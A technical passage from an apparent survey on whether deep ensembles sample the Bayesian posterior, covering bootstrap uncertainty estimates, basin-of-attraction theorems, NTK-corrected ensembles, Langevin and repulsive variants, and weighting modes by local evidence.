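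A model can also have a high marginal likelihood and predict poorly. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) shows that the prior can move the marginal likelihood anywhere between the lowest and highest values of the likelihood. A point mass on a maximiser gives the highest value, which the paper calls "maximum overfitting". Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose mean was a small neural network trained to maximise the marginal likelihood. The fitted model followed the training points closely and made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that the variational bound has the same weakness if the prior is concentrated on an overfitted solution and q is set equal to that prior. Under the proposition, an ensemble is optimal in those same conditions.

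When real ensembles do not overfit badly, their good predictions must come from the architecture and the training procedure, which determine which maximisers the runs find. The marginal likelihood does not distinguish a maximiser that generalises well from one that has memorised the training set.

The requirement that all members have exactly the same likelihood is also hard to meet in practice. If π_ens were the prior and the members' likelihoods differed, Bayes' rule would shift the posterior towards the networks that fit best. The posterior weights stay nearly equal only if the total log-likelihoods differ by much less than 1, or much less than 0.00002 per training image on CIFAR-10. Networks that fit the training set almost perfectly might satisfy this, but a weight penalty or early stopping usually prevents training from reaching the maximum likelihood.

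### The bootstrap as a route to the posterior

Fort and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles*, describe the bootstrap as the original theoretical motivation for deep ensembles. They also observe, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had, that ensembles do well without bootstrapping.

The classical bootstrap simulates collecting a new dataset. It draws n examples at random from the n available, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every example but gives each one a random weight, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution under which all sets of positive weights with a fixed total are equally likely. Both methods refit the model to many altered datasets and examine how much the fits vary.

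Jain and Bates use the bootstrap to estimate the mutual information between the label and the weights, the standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their first theorem gives its approximate value when the number of training examples n is large:

I(y; θ | x, D) ≈ (1/2n) Σ_k σ_k² / p_k

The sum runs over the classes, and p_k is the true probability of class k at input x. The posterior variance of the model's probability for that class is approximately σ_k²/n. It depends on the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights, and on how sensitive the prediction is to the weights.

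The formula comes from expanding the entropy around the average prediction. The constant terms cancel and the first-order terms average to zero. The second derivative of the entropy is −1/p_k, which leaves the variance divided by 2p_k. The variance comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In a well-behaved model with plenty of data, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse Fisher information divided by n.

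With two classes, the formula reduces to the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). If that probability has a posterior standard deviation of 0.02, the mutual information, using natural logarithms, is 0.0008 when p = 0.5 and about 0.0042 when p = 0.95. The same uncertainty about the probability therefore gives about five times as much mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. Doubling the amount of data halves the mutual information.

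The bootstrap estimator follows these steps.

1. Draw a set of random weights ξ₁, …, ξₙ for the training examples.
2. Find the θ that maximises Σᵢ ξᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).
3. Repeat this B times, average the B predictions, and subtract their average entropy from the entropy of the average.

Jain and Bates's second theorem proves that the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to this estimate, I_b, converges to 1 as n grows. This holds because, in the limit, the bootstrap fits vary around the original fit in the same way as posterior samples do. They illustrated the theorem on a two-parameter logistic regression, where Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample the posterior reliably. One hundred bootstrap fits gave almost the same epistemic uncertainty as the posterior samples.

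### Separating the data from the seed

A trained network depends on the random seed as well as the data. Write p(b, s) for the prediction of a network trained on altered dataset b with seed s. By adding and subtracting one term, Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into two parts, I_b = I_resampling + I_seeds, where

I_resampling = H( E_b E_s p(b, s) ) − E_b H( E_s p(b, s) )

I_seeds = E_b [ H( E_s p(b, s) ) − E_s H( p(b, s) ) ]

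The resampling part measures how much the seed-averaged prediction changes from one dataset to another, and the seed part measures how much predictions vary among networks trained on the same dataset.

A small example has two altered datasets and two seeds. The networks trained on one dataset give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and those trained on the other give 0.7 and 0.3. The averages for the datasets are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6. The resampling part is 0.03 bits and the seed part is 0.13 bits, for a total of 0.16 bits.

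A deep ensemble's disagreement has the same formula as the seed part but uses the original dataset. It omits the resampling part, and some critics argue that it omits other sources of uncertainty too. The case for ensembles therefore depends on the seed part being larger than the resampling part.

Jain and Bates tested this on four classification tasks. For each task, they trained an ensemble of B networks on the original data and another on each of B reweighted versions. With B = 25, that makes 650 networks per task.

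On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 15 passes through the data. Single networks reached 83% accuracy and the ensemble 89%. They also trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The ISIC task was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, with only 900 training images, so they trained a small two-layer network on features from a fixed, pretrained network. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles on four topics, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with 14.5 million parameters.

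Each ratio in the table is the slope of a line fitted through the origin, with one point for each test input. The last column compares how the ensemble estimate and the seed part rank the test inputs.

| Dataset | Networks per ensemble | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
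| ImageNet | 10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ISIC | 25 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| AG News | 25 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The seed part was larger in all four tasks. Based on these slopes, the ensemble estimate was about 88% of the whole bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10, 71% on ImageNet, 64% on AG News and 51% on ISIC. An ensemble would therefore miss about half of the measured uncertainty on ISIC, the medical task, which had the least data.

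The resampling ratios are probably somewhat too high, because an average over B seeds still contains some seed noise, which adds roughly 1/B to the ratio. Subtracting 1/B would lower the ratio to about 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.20 for ImageNet.

All the ISIC networks shared the same pretrained features, so the seed could change only the small network on top. This seems a more likely reason for the ISIC result than the small dataset alone, because when Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its training images, the resampling ratio rose only to 0.21. In AG News, too, everything except the final layer started from the same pretrained weights. The large seed parts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to fine-tuned models.

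The ensemble estimate and the seed part both measure disagreement between seeds, one on the original data and the other on reweighted versions of it. One would expect them to be similar, so their close match is less informative than it looks. The experiments did not compare either quantity with the posterior of a neural network.

### A theorem for models in which seeds do not matter

The convergence theorem assumes that some setting θ₀ of the weights produced the data, and that θ₀ is identifiable, meaning the data can distinguish it from every other setting. It also requires an invertible Fisher information matrix and training that comes very close to the best fit.

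Under these assumptions the seed would hardly matter. With enough data, each altered dataset has one best setting, and every training run gets close to it. The differences between seeds then shrink faster than the differences between datasets, so the resampling part accounts for almost all of I_b. A deep ensemble would capture only a tiny fraction of the correct epistemic uncertainty, because its members would be nearly the same network.

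The theorem justifies the part of the bootstrap that deep ensembles leave out. In the experiments, the effect of the random seed dominated, which suggests that the networks were far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Neural networks are known to violate those conditions. Reordering the hidden units produces equivalent weight settings, the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks makes the Fisher information matrix singular, and training can reach modes that compute different functions. Jain and Bates themselves call correct specification and identifiability "tenuous" for deep networks.

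Resampling may capture the spread within each mode, but seeds capture the spread between modes only if training reaches each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. Neither theorem addresses whether it does. Some of the variation between seeds may also be noise from incomplete training. If networks trained for 15 epochs disagree partly because training stopped early, longer training could reduce the disagreement without any new data.

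### When reweighting the data has little effect

The kind of bootstrap that Jain and Bates used may also have kept the resampling part small. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting training examples differently affects a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can classify them all correctly. Once every example has a loss near zero, trading one off against another can barely reduce the total loss.

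Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, turn this into a proposition about ensembles. They assume that the network can separate the training classes perfectly, that the penalty on large network weights shrinks towards zero, and that the example weights stay within fixed bounds. They also assume that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. Training then converges to a solution with the largest possible margin, a measure of how clearly the network separates the classes, whatever the example weights are. The Bayesian bootstrap and a deep ensemble can therefore reach the same solutions.

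They tested this with ensembles of four networks, training each network until it classified every training image correctly and then for 1,000 more epochs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the deep ensemble had 99.33% test accuracy and the bootstrap ensemble had 99.17%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the figures were 91.52% and 91.21%. The differences almost vanished when both methods started from trained networks.

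The proposition is about which solutions are possible, not how likely each one is. Wu and Williamson note that reweighting could still steer a network towards a different basin of attraction early in training. So their result does not show that the two ensembles represent the same distribution.

It does cast doubt on the low resampling figures. If reweighting barely changes a network, the resampling part will be small even if a new dataset would change the network a lot. Jain and Bates chose Dirichlet weights because these keep every example in the training set. When they switched to the classical bootstrap, which omits some examples, the resampling ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell slightly on ISIC, from 0.66 to 0.61. The seed part was larger with both methods. The weights' fading effect probably doesn't fully explain the low figures, because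 Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNet-18, restores some of that effect.

Wu and Williamson suggest a more basic problem. They use the martingale posterior, a framework in which one specifies a distribution for future data instead of a prior on the weights. One repeatedly simulates future data and fits the model to them, and the fitted models are samples from a posterior under some implied prior. The Bayesian bootstrap is the special case in which all future data are copies of the training examples, and according to their proposition a deep ensemble is nearly the same thing. This gives another reason to call the ensemble exact, but only under the assumption that future data repeat the training examples, which is plainly false for photographs.

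Their alternative, MixupMP, trains each network on both slightly altered training images and blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. With four networks on CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble reached 96.8% accuracy, and MixupMP reached 97.8% when the two kinds of image had equal weight. Calibration got worse, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. Giving the blends a tenth of the weight reduced the gap to 0.5 points and still raised accuracy to 97.1%. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the blending itself, since it also improved a single network from 96.1% to 96.9%.

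## The view that repeated training does not sample the posterior

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proved in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (2023) that training does not, in general, reach each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. How often training ends in a mode depends on the starting distribution and the mode's basin of attraction, not on the mode's posterior probability. They conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

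### Where training runs end

Let Q₀ be the starting distribution, let m₁, m₂ and so on be the local minima of the training loss ℓ, and let Bᵢ be the basin of attraction of mᵢ. Wild and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Their Theorem 1 gives the distribution of each member's weights after unlimited training:

Q_∞ = Σᵢ Q₀(Bᵢ) δ(θ − mᵢ)

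Q₀(Bᵢ) is the probability that a random starting point falls in basin i. Each ensemble member ends at minimum i with that probability, independently of the others.

The proof follows a single run.

1. The loss changes at the rate −‖∇ℓ‖², so it never rises.
2. The theorem assumes that the loss grows without limit far from the origin, which a weight penalty ensures. The run therefore cannot drift off to infinity.
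3. A technical condition, the Łojasiewicz inequality, keeps the gradient from becoming too small relative to the remaining drop in the loss. This forces the run to settle at one point instead of wandering forever.
4. Starting points that lead to a saddle point have zero total volume, so the run ends at a local minimum with probability one.

The starting point determines the minimum, and the only randomness is in the draw of the starting point.

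Wild and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a single weight and the loss

ℓ(θ) = (3/2)(θ⁴/4 + θ³/3 − θ²) − 3/8

The loss has its global minimum at −2, where it is −4.375, and a worse local minimum at 1, where it is −1. The basins meet at 0, so if the starting points are drawn from a standard normal distribution, half the runs end at each minimum. If ℓ is a negative log-likelihood and the prior is also standard normal, about 87% of the posterior probability lies to the left of 0.

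Ten times as much data, in the same proportions, would multiply the negative log-likelihood ℓ by ten and move almost all of the posterior to the left. The ensemble would still split evenly, because gradient flow on 10ℓ follows the same paths as on ℓ, only faster. But moving the centre of the starting distribution from 0 to 1 would send 84% of the runs to the worse minimum, even though the data and prior stayed the same.

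When M members are initialized from the original starting distribution, the fraction that ends at −2 has a standard deviation of 0.5/√M, which is 0.22 for five members and 0.005 for 10,000. The fraction in the larger ensemble will therefore be very close to one half, but the posterior share is 0.87.

Real training departs from the theorem in two ways. First, it uses random batches of data, so one starting point can lead to several minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that training at a constant learning rate moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it. This noise can spread samples around a mode, but it does not make the number of runs per mode match the posterior. Second, real networks have continuous families of minima, while the theorem assumes a countable set. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers, gives these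 degenerate minima as one reason neural network posteriors are hard to sample. Wild and colleagues accept that their assumption is a simplification, and say that a very similar result, with the same dependence on Q₀, holds without it.

Basin shares could still resemble posterior shares in practice, since a broad mode may also have a broad basin. Skalse, Louis and co-authors estimated how often stochastic gradient descent converges on a given function and found that this correlated strongly with the function's posterior probability, which they estimated using Gaussian processes. This is the best evidence against reading Theorem 1 too pessimistically. However, when probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, a function can turn up ten times too often without much effect on the correlation.

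Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams had earlier accepted the same mechanism but drawn a more favorable conclusion. A limited number of training steps transforms the starting distribution, and they treat the result as an approximate posterior. By tracking how the entropy changes at each step, they estimate a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood and use this bound to measure the quality of the approximation. Training must stop early because, at full convergence, the distribution collapses to isolated points, its entropy falls to minus infinity and the bound becomes useless.

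### Linear regression, where training is exact sampling

For one kind of model, training from random starting points does sample the posterior exactly. Matthews, Hron and colleagues described this method, called "sample-then-optimize", at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

Suppose a linear model with p weights θ is trained on n examples, where p is larger than n. Each row of the matrix Φ contains the features of one example, and the rows are assumed to be linearly independent. The prior on the weights is a standard normal, N(0, I). If the labels y contain no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the weights that satisfy Φθ = y. Training uses gradient descent on ½‖Φθ − y‖² from a starting point θ₀.

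1. Each step changes θ by −ηΦᵀ(Φθ − y), where η is the step size. This is always a combination of the rows of Φ.
2. Training therefore never changes the part of θ₀ that is perpendicular to all the rows. In the remaining directions, only one set of values fits the labels, and training converges to it.
3. The end point is θ_∞ = θ₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(y − Φθ₀).
4. If θ₀ is a draw from N(0, I), then θ_∞ has a normal distribution with mean Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y and covariance I − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φ.

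The textbook formula for conditioning N(0, I) on Φθ = y gives the same mean and covariance as the distribution of trained models, so each trained model is an exact, independent posterior sample.

For example, suppose there are two weights and the data require θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. From a starting point (a, b), training moves diagonally and stops at (1 + s, 1 − s), where s = (a − b)/2. If a and b are independent standard normals, s is normal with mean 0 and variance ½. Along the line of solutions, the prior density is proportional to exp(−s²), which gives the same distribution.

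The solutions form one flat, connected set rather than separate basins, and the starting point determines only where on that set the run ends.

Even so, the prior has to match how training moves the weights. If the second weight has a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, plain gradient descent from a prior draw gives s mean 0 and variance 1.25, but the correct posterior has mean −0.6 and variance 0.8. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, whereas conditioning on the data shifts the weight with the wider prior more.

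The method also extends to noisy labels. If the noise has variance σ², one adds a fresh draw of noise ε to the labels and minimises

‖y + ε − Φθ‖²/σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The solution is A⁻¹(θ₀ + Φᵀ(y + ε)/σ²), where A = I + ΦᵀΦ/σ² is the inverse of the posterior covariance. The solution's mean is the posterior mean. The random part, θ₀ + Φᵀε/σ², has covariance A, so the solution has covariance A⁻¹A A⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. *Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) uses the same argument and notes that the uncertainty splits into a part from the prior and a part from the likelihood. A standard deep ensemble adds no noise to its labels, so it lacks the likelihood part. Researchers have also applied variants of this objective directly to neural networks, but *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*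 (2024) warns that the approximation may be very crude. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) instead estimates uncertainty by sampling a linear model that stands in for the network.

### Very wide networks

Training does not sample the posterior of very wide networks, even though they behave almost like linear models. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why and proposes a fix.

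As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and with a suitable scaling of the weights, training moves each weight so little that the network stays equal to its linear approximation around the starting point:

f(x, θ) = f₀(x) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the untrained network. Two kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs, describe this limit. The first, K, is the covariance of the untrained network's outputs over random starting weights, so f₀ is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel K. The second is the neural tangent kernel Θ, the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, which determines how fitting one example changes the prediction for another. Training on squared error, with training inputs X and labels Y, ends at

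f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

This has the same form as the end point for linear regression. It would be a posterior sample if f₀ came from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ or a multiple of Θ, but f₀ has kernel K. The tangent kernel Θ is K plus a contribution from the layers before the last, because training adjusts those layers too. In the linear approximation, the random starting values of those layers add no matching variance to f₀. The two-weight example with unequal prior variances has a similar mismatch.

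One fix is to train only the last layer. The tangent kernel is then K, and each trained network is an exact posterior sample, but the earlier layers keep their random initial weights.

He and colleagues instead train all the layers and add the missing variance by hand. For each member they draw a second, independent set of starting weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result θ*. They then add a fixed random function to the network's output:

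δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · θ*

In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of f₀ and has kernel Θ − K, so the sum f₀ + δ has kernel Θ. Training changes only f, and the trained sum is an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ. For noisy labels, He and colleagues also add noise to the training labels and penalise movement away from the starting weights.

They prove that the repaired ensemble has at least as much variance as a standard deep ensemble, which has at least as much as an ensemble with only the last layer trained. The repaired and standard ensembles, which both train all layers, have the same average predictions. For example, suppose there is one training input and one test input, K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, and Θ is 2 and 1.2 respectively. The predictive variances are then 1.28 for the repaired ensemble, 0.76 for the standard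 one and 0.75 for last-layer training.

A wide Bayesian network with its weight prior set to the starting distribution has prior kernel K. The repaired ensemble instead samples the exact posterior for a prior with kernel Θ, which comes from the training method, so it does not sample the original network's posterior. The analysis covers only networks whose weights barely move during training, which He and colleagues list as a limitation.

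The practical results were mixed. With 20 training points in two clusters and hidden layers of 512 units, the repaired ensemble closely matched the exact posterior, while standard ensembles were overconfident away from the data. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on the first 700,000 records of a chronological flight-delay dataset and tested on later ones. The repaired ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when the test data resembled the training data, but better as the data shifted.

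On handwritten digits, ten-member repaired ensembles made about 0.2% more errors. When He and colleagues mixed in images of letters and counted every prediction on those as wrong, the error rate among predictions with more than 60% confidence was over 15% lower than for the other methods. When they replaced the digits with CIFAR-10 and the letters with photographs of house numbers, the error rate among confident predictions did not clearly differ between methods.

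### Noise and repulsion

Ordinary networks have separate basins as well as a mismatch in variance. Most repairs keep the ensemble but change the training step, by adding noise or making the members repel each other.

In the table, M is the number of members, gᵢ is the gradient of the log posterior at member i, η is the step size and Zᵢ is fresh standard normal noise. The kernel kᵢⱼ is close to 1 when members i and j are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights of member i.

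| Ensemble | Change to member i in one step | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | η gᵢ | The minima, weighted by the starting probability of their basins |
| Langevin | η gᵢ + √(2η) Zᵢ | The posterior, for unlimited time and tiny steps |
| Repulsive | η [gᵢ − Σⱼ ∇ᵢkᵢⱼ / Σⱼ kᵢⱼ] | The posterior, for infinitely many members as well |
| Stein | (η/M) Σⱼ [kᵢⱼ gⱼ + ∇ⱼkᵢⱼ] | The posterior, for infinitely many members and under conditions on the start and the kernel |
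| Repulsive Langevin | η [gᵢ + c∇μ(θᵢ) − (c/M) Σⱼ ∇ᵢkᵢⱼ] + √(2η) Zᵢ | A unique distribution other than the posterior |

The Langevin rule adds noise of exactly the right size for the posterior to be its stationary distribution. Wild and colleagues derive it by searching over distributions Q of weights instead of single settings. With prior P, they minimise

L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λ KL(Q ‖ P)

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and λ = 1, the posterior is the only minimiser, and the Langevin ensemble descends towards it. Without the second term, any distribution over the global minima is optimal, an ambiguity that Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also met in their argument that an ensemble is exact under a learned prior. A deep ensemble descends on the objective without the second term, and it misses the optimum whenever some runs end at local minima that are not global.

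Noise corrects the share of members in each mode by letting them cross between basins. On the one-weight example, Wild and colleagues ran 300 Langevin members for 100,000 steps, and the end points matched the posterior. Crossing was easy because the log posterior density at the boundary is only 2.2 below the left peak and 0.2 below the right one. The typical crossing time grows exponentially with the height of this barrier, and for a network trained on 50,000 images, a barrier of 0.01 in the average loss is 500 in the total loss.

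Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, reach the same rule by giving the sampler a temperature that scales the noise. At temperature zero the sampler reduces to gradient descent, and hence to a deep ensemble. They point out that the noise becomes very small for large datasets, and infer that existing deep ensembles already approximate the posterior in some sense, with a small bias. This is reasonable for the width of each mode, which also shrinks as data accumulate, but it does not follow for how much of the posterior probability each mode holds. In the one-weight example, ten times as much data moves the posterior further from the ensemble's even split between modes.

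D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, replace the noise with repulsion. Let ρ be the current distribution of the members and π the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ to π falls fastest if each member moves in the direction

∇ log π(θ) − ∇ log ρ(θ)

The first term moves a member toward higher posterior density, and the second pushes it away from crowded regions. When ρ equals π, the terms cancel and the members stop moving. With finitely many members, ρ has no smooth density, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate one by placing a kernel on each member, which gives the ratio in the table. The estimate and the convergence become exact only with infinitely many members. With one member there is no repulsion, so the rule is ordinary training.

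Repulsion between weights can also be satisfied by relabelled copies of one network, so D'Angelo and Fortuin apply the repulsion to the members' outputs as well. Write fᵢ for the outputs of member i on a batch of training inputs and Jᵢ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to its weights. One step changes the weights by

η Jᵢᵀ [ ∇ log p(fᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇ᵢk(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) ]

where the gradients inside the brackets are with respect to fᵢ. The theory behind this rule describes functions that can move freely, in which case they approach the posterior over functions. The algorithm compares functions only on a batch of inputs and can change them only through the weights. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave the effect of Jᵢ on the theory to future work, so the proof does not fully cover the algorithm.

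Stein variational gradient descent is an older, related method. Each member follows an average of all the members' gradients, weighted by a kernel that favours nearby members, plus a repulsive term. D'Angelo and Fortuin argue that this averaging can mislead when the posterior has several modes, because closeness in weight space is a poor guide to which gradients are relevant. If the members are far apart, the kernel between them is almost zero and each follows its own gradient, as in a deep ensemble.

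Wild and colleagues obtain repulsion another way, by adding a penalty to L(Q) based on the maximum mean discrepancy. This discrepancy compares how similar draws from Q are to one another with how similar they are to draws from the prior. In the table, c is the strength of the penalty and μ(θ) is the average kernel value between θ and draws from the prior. With this penalty alone and no noise, convergence can fail, because for any number of members there is an arrangement in which all the forces balance, and an ensemble that starts there never moves. Adding the noise restores a unique limit, and Wild and colleagues prove that the ensemble reaches it as time and the number of members grow. The limit minimises an objective with both penalties, so it is not the Bayesian posterior.

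Greedy selection builds an ensemble from a pool of trained networks by repeatedly adding the network that most improves some score, such as one that rewards posterior density and penalises similarity to the members already chosen. Suppose the score starts at zero, adding a network never lowers it, and each network adds less as the ensemble grows. A classical theorem then guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any ensemble of that size from the pool could achieve. However, the ensemble approaches the posterior only if the score and the pool are suited to that purpose.

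### Why the repairs gain little

Wild and colleagues compared three of these methods on eight standard regression datasets. Each ensemble had five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Langevin | Repulsive Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm | 0.33 ± 0.1 | 13.25 ± 4.3 | 0.46 ± 0.1 |
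| Concrete | 6.10 ± 0.3 | 5.11 ± 0.2 | 8.30 ± 0.6 |
| Energy | 2.83 ± 0.2 | 2.43 ± 0.1 | 4.01 ± 0.3 |
| Naval | −0.40 ± 0.3 | 3.46 ± 2.4 | −3.04 ± 0.2 |
| Power | 13.70 ± 2.6 | 13.87 ± 2.3 | 23.21 ± 2.0 |
| Protein | 11.22 ± 2.2 | 43.20 ± 12.5 | 48.80 ± 2.1 |
| Wine | 14.65 ± 1.9 | 13.73 ± 1.4 | 7.13 ± 0.6 |
| Yacht | 2.20 ± 0.4 | 1.64 ± 0.1 | 7.80 ± 2.7 |

The deep ensemble and the Langevin ensemble each had the best average on three datasets, and the repulsive version on two. These mixed results may partly come from the settings. Wild and colleagues used the mean squared error as the loss and the same noise level, λ = 0.0001, for every dataset. With n training examples, this amounts to assuming a label noise variance of λn/2, which is 0.05 for 1,000 examples and 0.5 for 10,000. The assumed label noise in the Langevin runs therefore grew with the size of the dataset for no statistical reason,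 which makes the comparison a weak test of the posterior itself.

Their own explanation is that an ensemble has far fewer members than the loss has minima. They demonstrated this with the loss −|sin θ| on an interval that contains 2,000 identical minima. Under each of the three methods, 20 members started at the same random points and ended in the same minima, with 16 of them alone in theirs. (The other four may only share a bar of the histogram, since chance would put an average of about 0.1 pairs in the same minimum.) Repulsion has little effect when the members are already apart. The noise was also far too weak to move members between minima, because the barriers were 1,000 times as high as λ, so it only made each member jitter within its own minimum.

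The example explains why the methods give similar results in practice, but it can't show that the shares of the modes are unimportant. Its minima are identical and its starting distribution is uniform, so each basin's share of the ensemble already matches its share under the posterior, and the repairs had no error to correct. When the two shares differ, as in the one-weight example, a short Langevin run with high barriers doesn't correct the error. Correcting it without waiting for members to cross the barriers requires an estimate of each mode's local evidence.

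Repulsion between functions has had more success on small problems. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Fortuin found that it closely reproduced the uncertainty of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo between two clusters of data, while deep ensembles and repulsion between weights did not. On images, they compared accuracy and how well the entropy of the prediction distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, measured as the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher entropy than a familiar one.

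On Fashion-MNIST, the best function-space version raised this score from 0.958 to 0.971 and accuracy from 91.1% to 91.2%. On CIFAR-10, the function-space versions lowered the score from 0.843 to about 0.79 and accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8–84.9%. Repulsion between weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to as much as 85.9%, but the plain ensemble still recognised unfamiliar images best when judged by entropy.

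The tests by Duffield and colleagues are more favourable to noise. They trained a network with 2.7 million weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The test loss got worse when they reduced the temperature towards zero, where the method becomes a deep ensemble.

Duffield and colleagues also fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on science textbooks. Ten noisy members completed 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan, a language absent from the fine-tuning data. The members' disagreement separated the two languages with a score of 0.95, on the same scale as for the images, while the total uncertainty of a single fine-tuned model scored 0.80. The single model had the lower loss on the English statements, 4.20 against 4.40. Samples from one long chain did not improve the estimate of epistemic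 uncertainty, which suggests separate runs mattered. They did not compare the noisy members with ten ordinary fine-tuned models, so the gain may come from having ten models and not from the noise.

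## Giving each mode its correct weight

An ensemble whose members cannot cross between modes can still match the posterior by weighting its members unequally. Bayes' rule gives the correct weights, but they depend on an integral over each mode's region, which is very hard to estimate for a large network.

### Local evidence as a weight

Divide the weight space into regions R₁ to R_K, one around each mode. The local evidence of mode k is

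Z_k = ∫_{R_k} p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Together the regions cover the whole space, so the local evidences add up to p(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of region k is therefore

w_k = Z_k / Σⱼ Zⱼ

and the posterior predictive splits into one part per mode:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_k w_k p_k(y | x, D)

Here p_k is the average prediction under the posterior restricted to region k. A chain that explores the region well can estimate p_k. A single trained network gives only the prediction at the region's peak, so a deep ensemble with correct weights would combine the regions in the right proportions but still ignore the posterior's spread within each one.

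Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) state in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* that these weights reproduce the exact posterior when the regions are well separated, the ensemble includes all of them, and each chain fully explores its own region. An approximation that is too narrow for its region misses some of the local evidence.

Duplicate runs of the same mode also distort the weights. Suppose modes A and B have equal local evidence, and two runs end in A while one ends in B. Weighting each run in proportion to its local evidence gives A two thirds of the total weight instead of half. Merging the runs that reached the same mode, and then weighting each mode once, corrects this.

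Merging doesn't help when there are so many modes that no two runs reach the same one, as Laurent and colleagues found for ResNet-18. For example, a posterior might have 2,000 modes with equal local evidence, half of type A and half of type B, where each type-A basin is nine times as likely as each type-B basin to contain the starting point. The posterior gives each type half the probability, but about 90% of training runs end in type A. Weighting the runs by local evidence doesn't correct this imbalance, because every mode has the same local evidence.

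The general solution is to weight each run by Z_k / q_k, where q_k is the probability that training ends in mode k. With few modes, the fraction of runs that reach each one estimates q_k, and the weighting amounts to merging duplicates. With a vast number of modes, each is reached at most once, so the runs give almost no information about q_k. Weighting an ensemble of five large networks this way would therefore require both Z_k and q_k for each member, and neither is known.

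### The Laplace formula and two basins

The simplest estimate of local evidence treats each mode as a Gaussian. Let θ_k be the peak and H_k the matrix of second derivatives of −log[p(D | θ) p(θ)] there. Near the peak,

log[p(D | θ) p(θ)] ≈ log[p(D | θ_k) p(θ_k)] − ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ − θ_k)

and integrating the Gaussian over all d weights gives

log Z_k ≈ log[p(D | θ_k) p(θ_k)] + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H_k

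The last term is the logarithm of the product of the Gaussian's standard deviations along its main axes. Local evidence is therefore the peak's height times the product of its widths along those axes, up to a constant shared by all modes.

In a simple example, a single weight has two basins. Basin A has a log peak of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while basin B has a log peak of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The local evidences are proportional to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and e⁻¹ × 0.5 = 0.184, so B has about 65% of the posterior probability even though its peak is lower.

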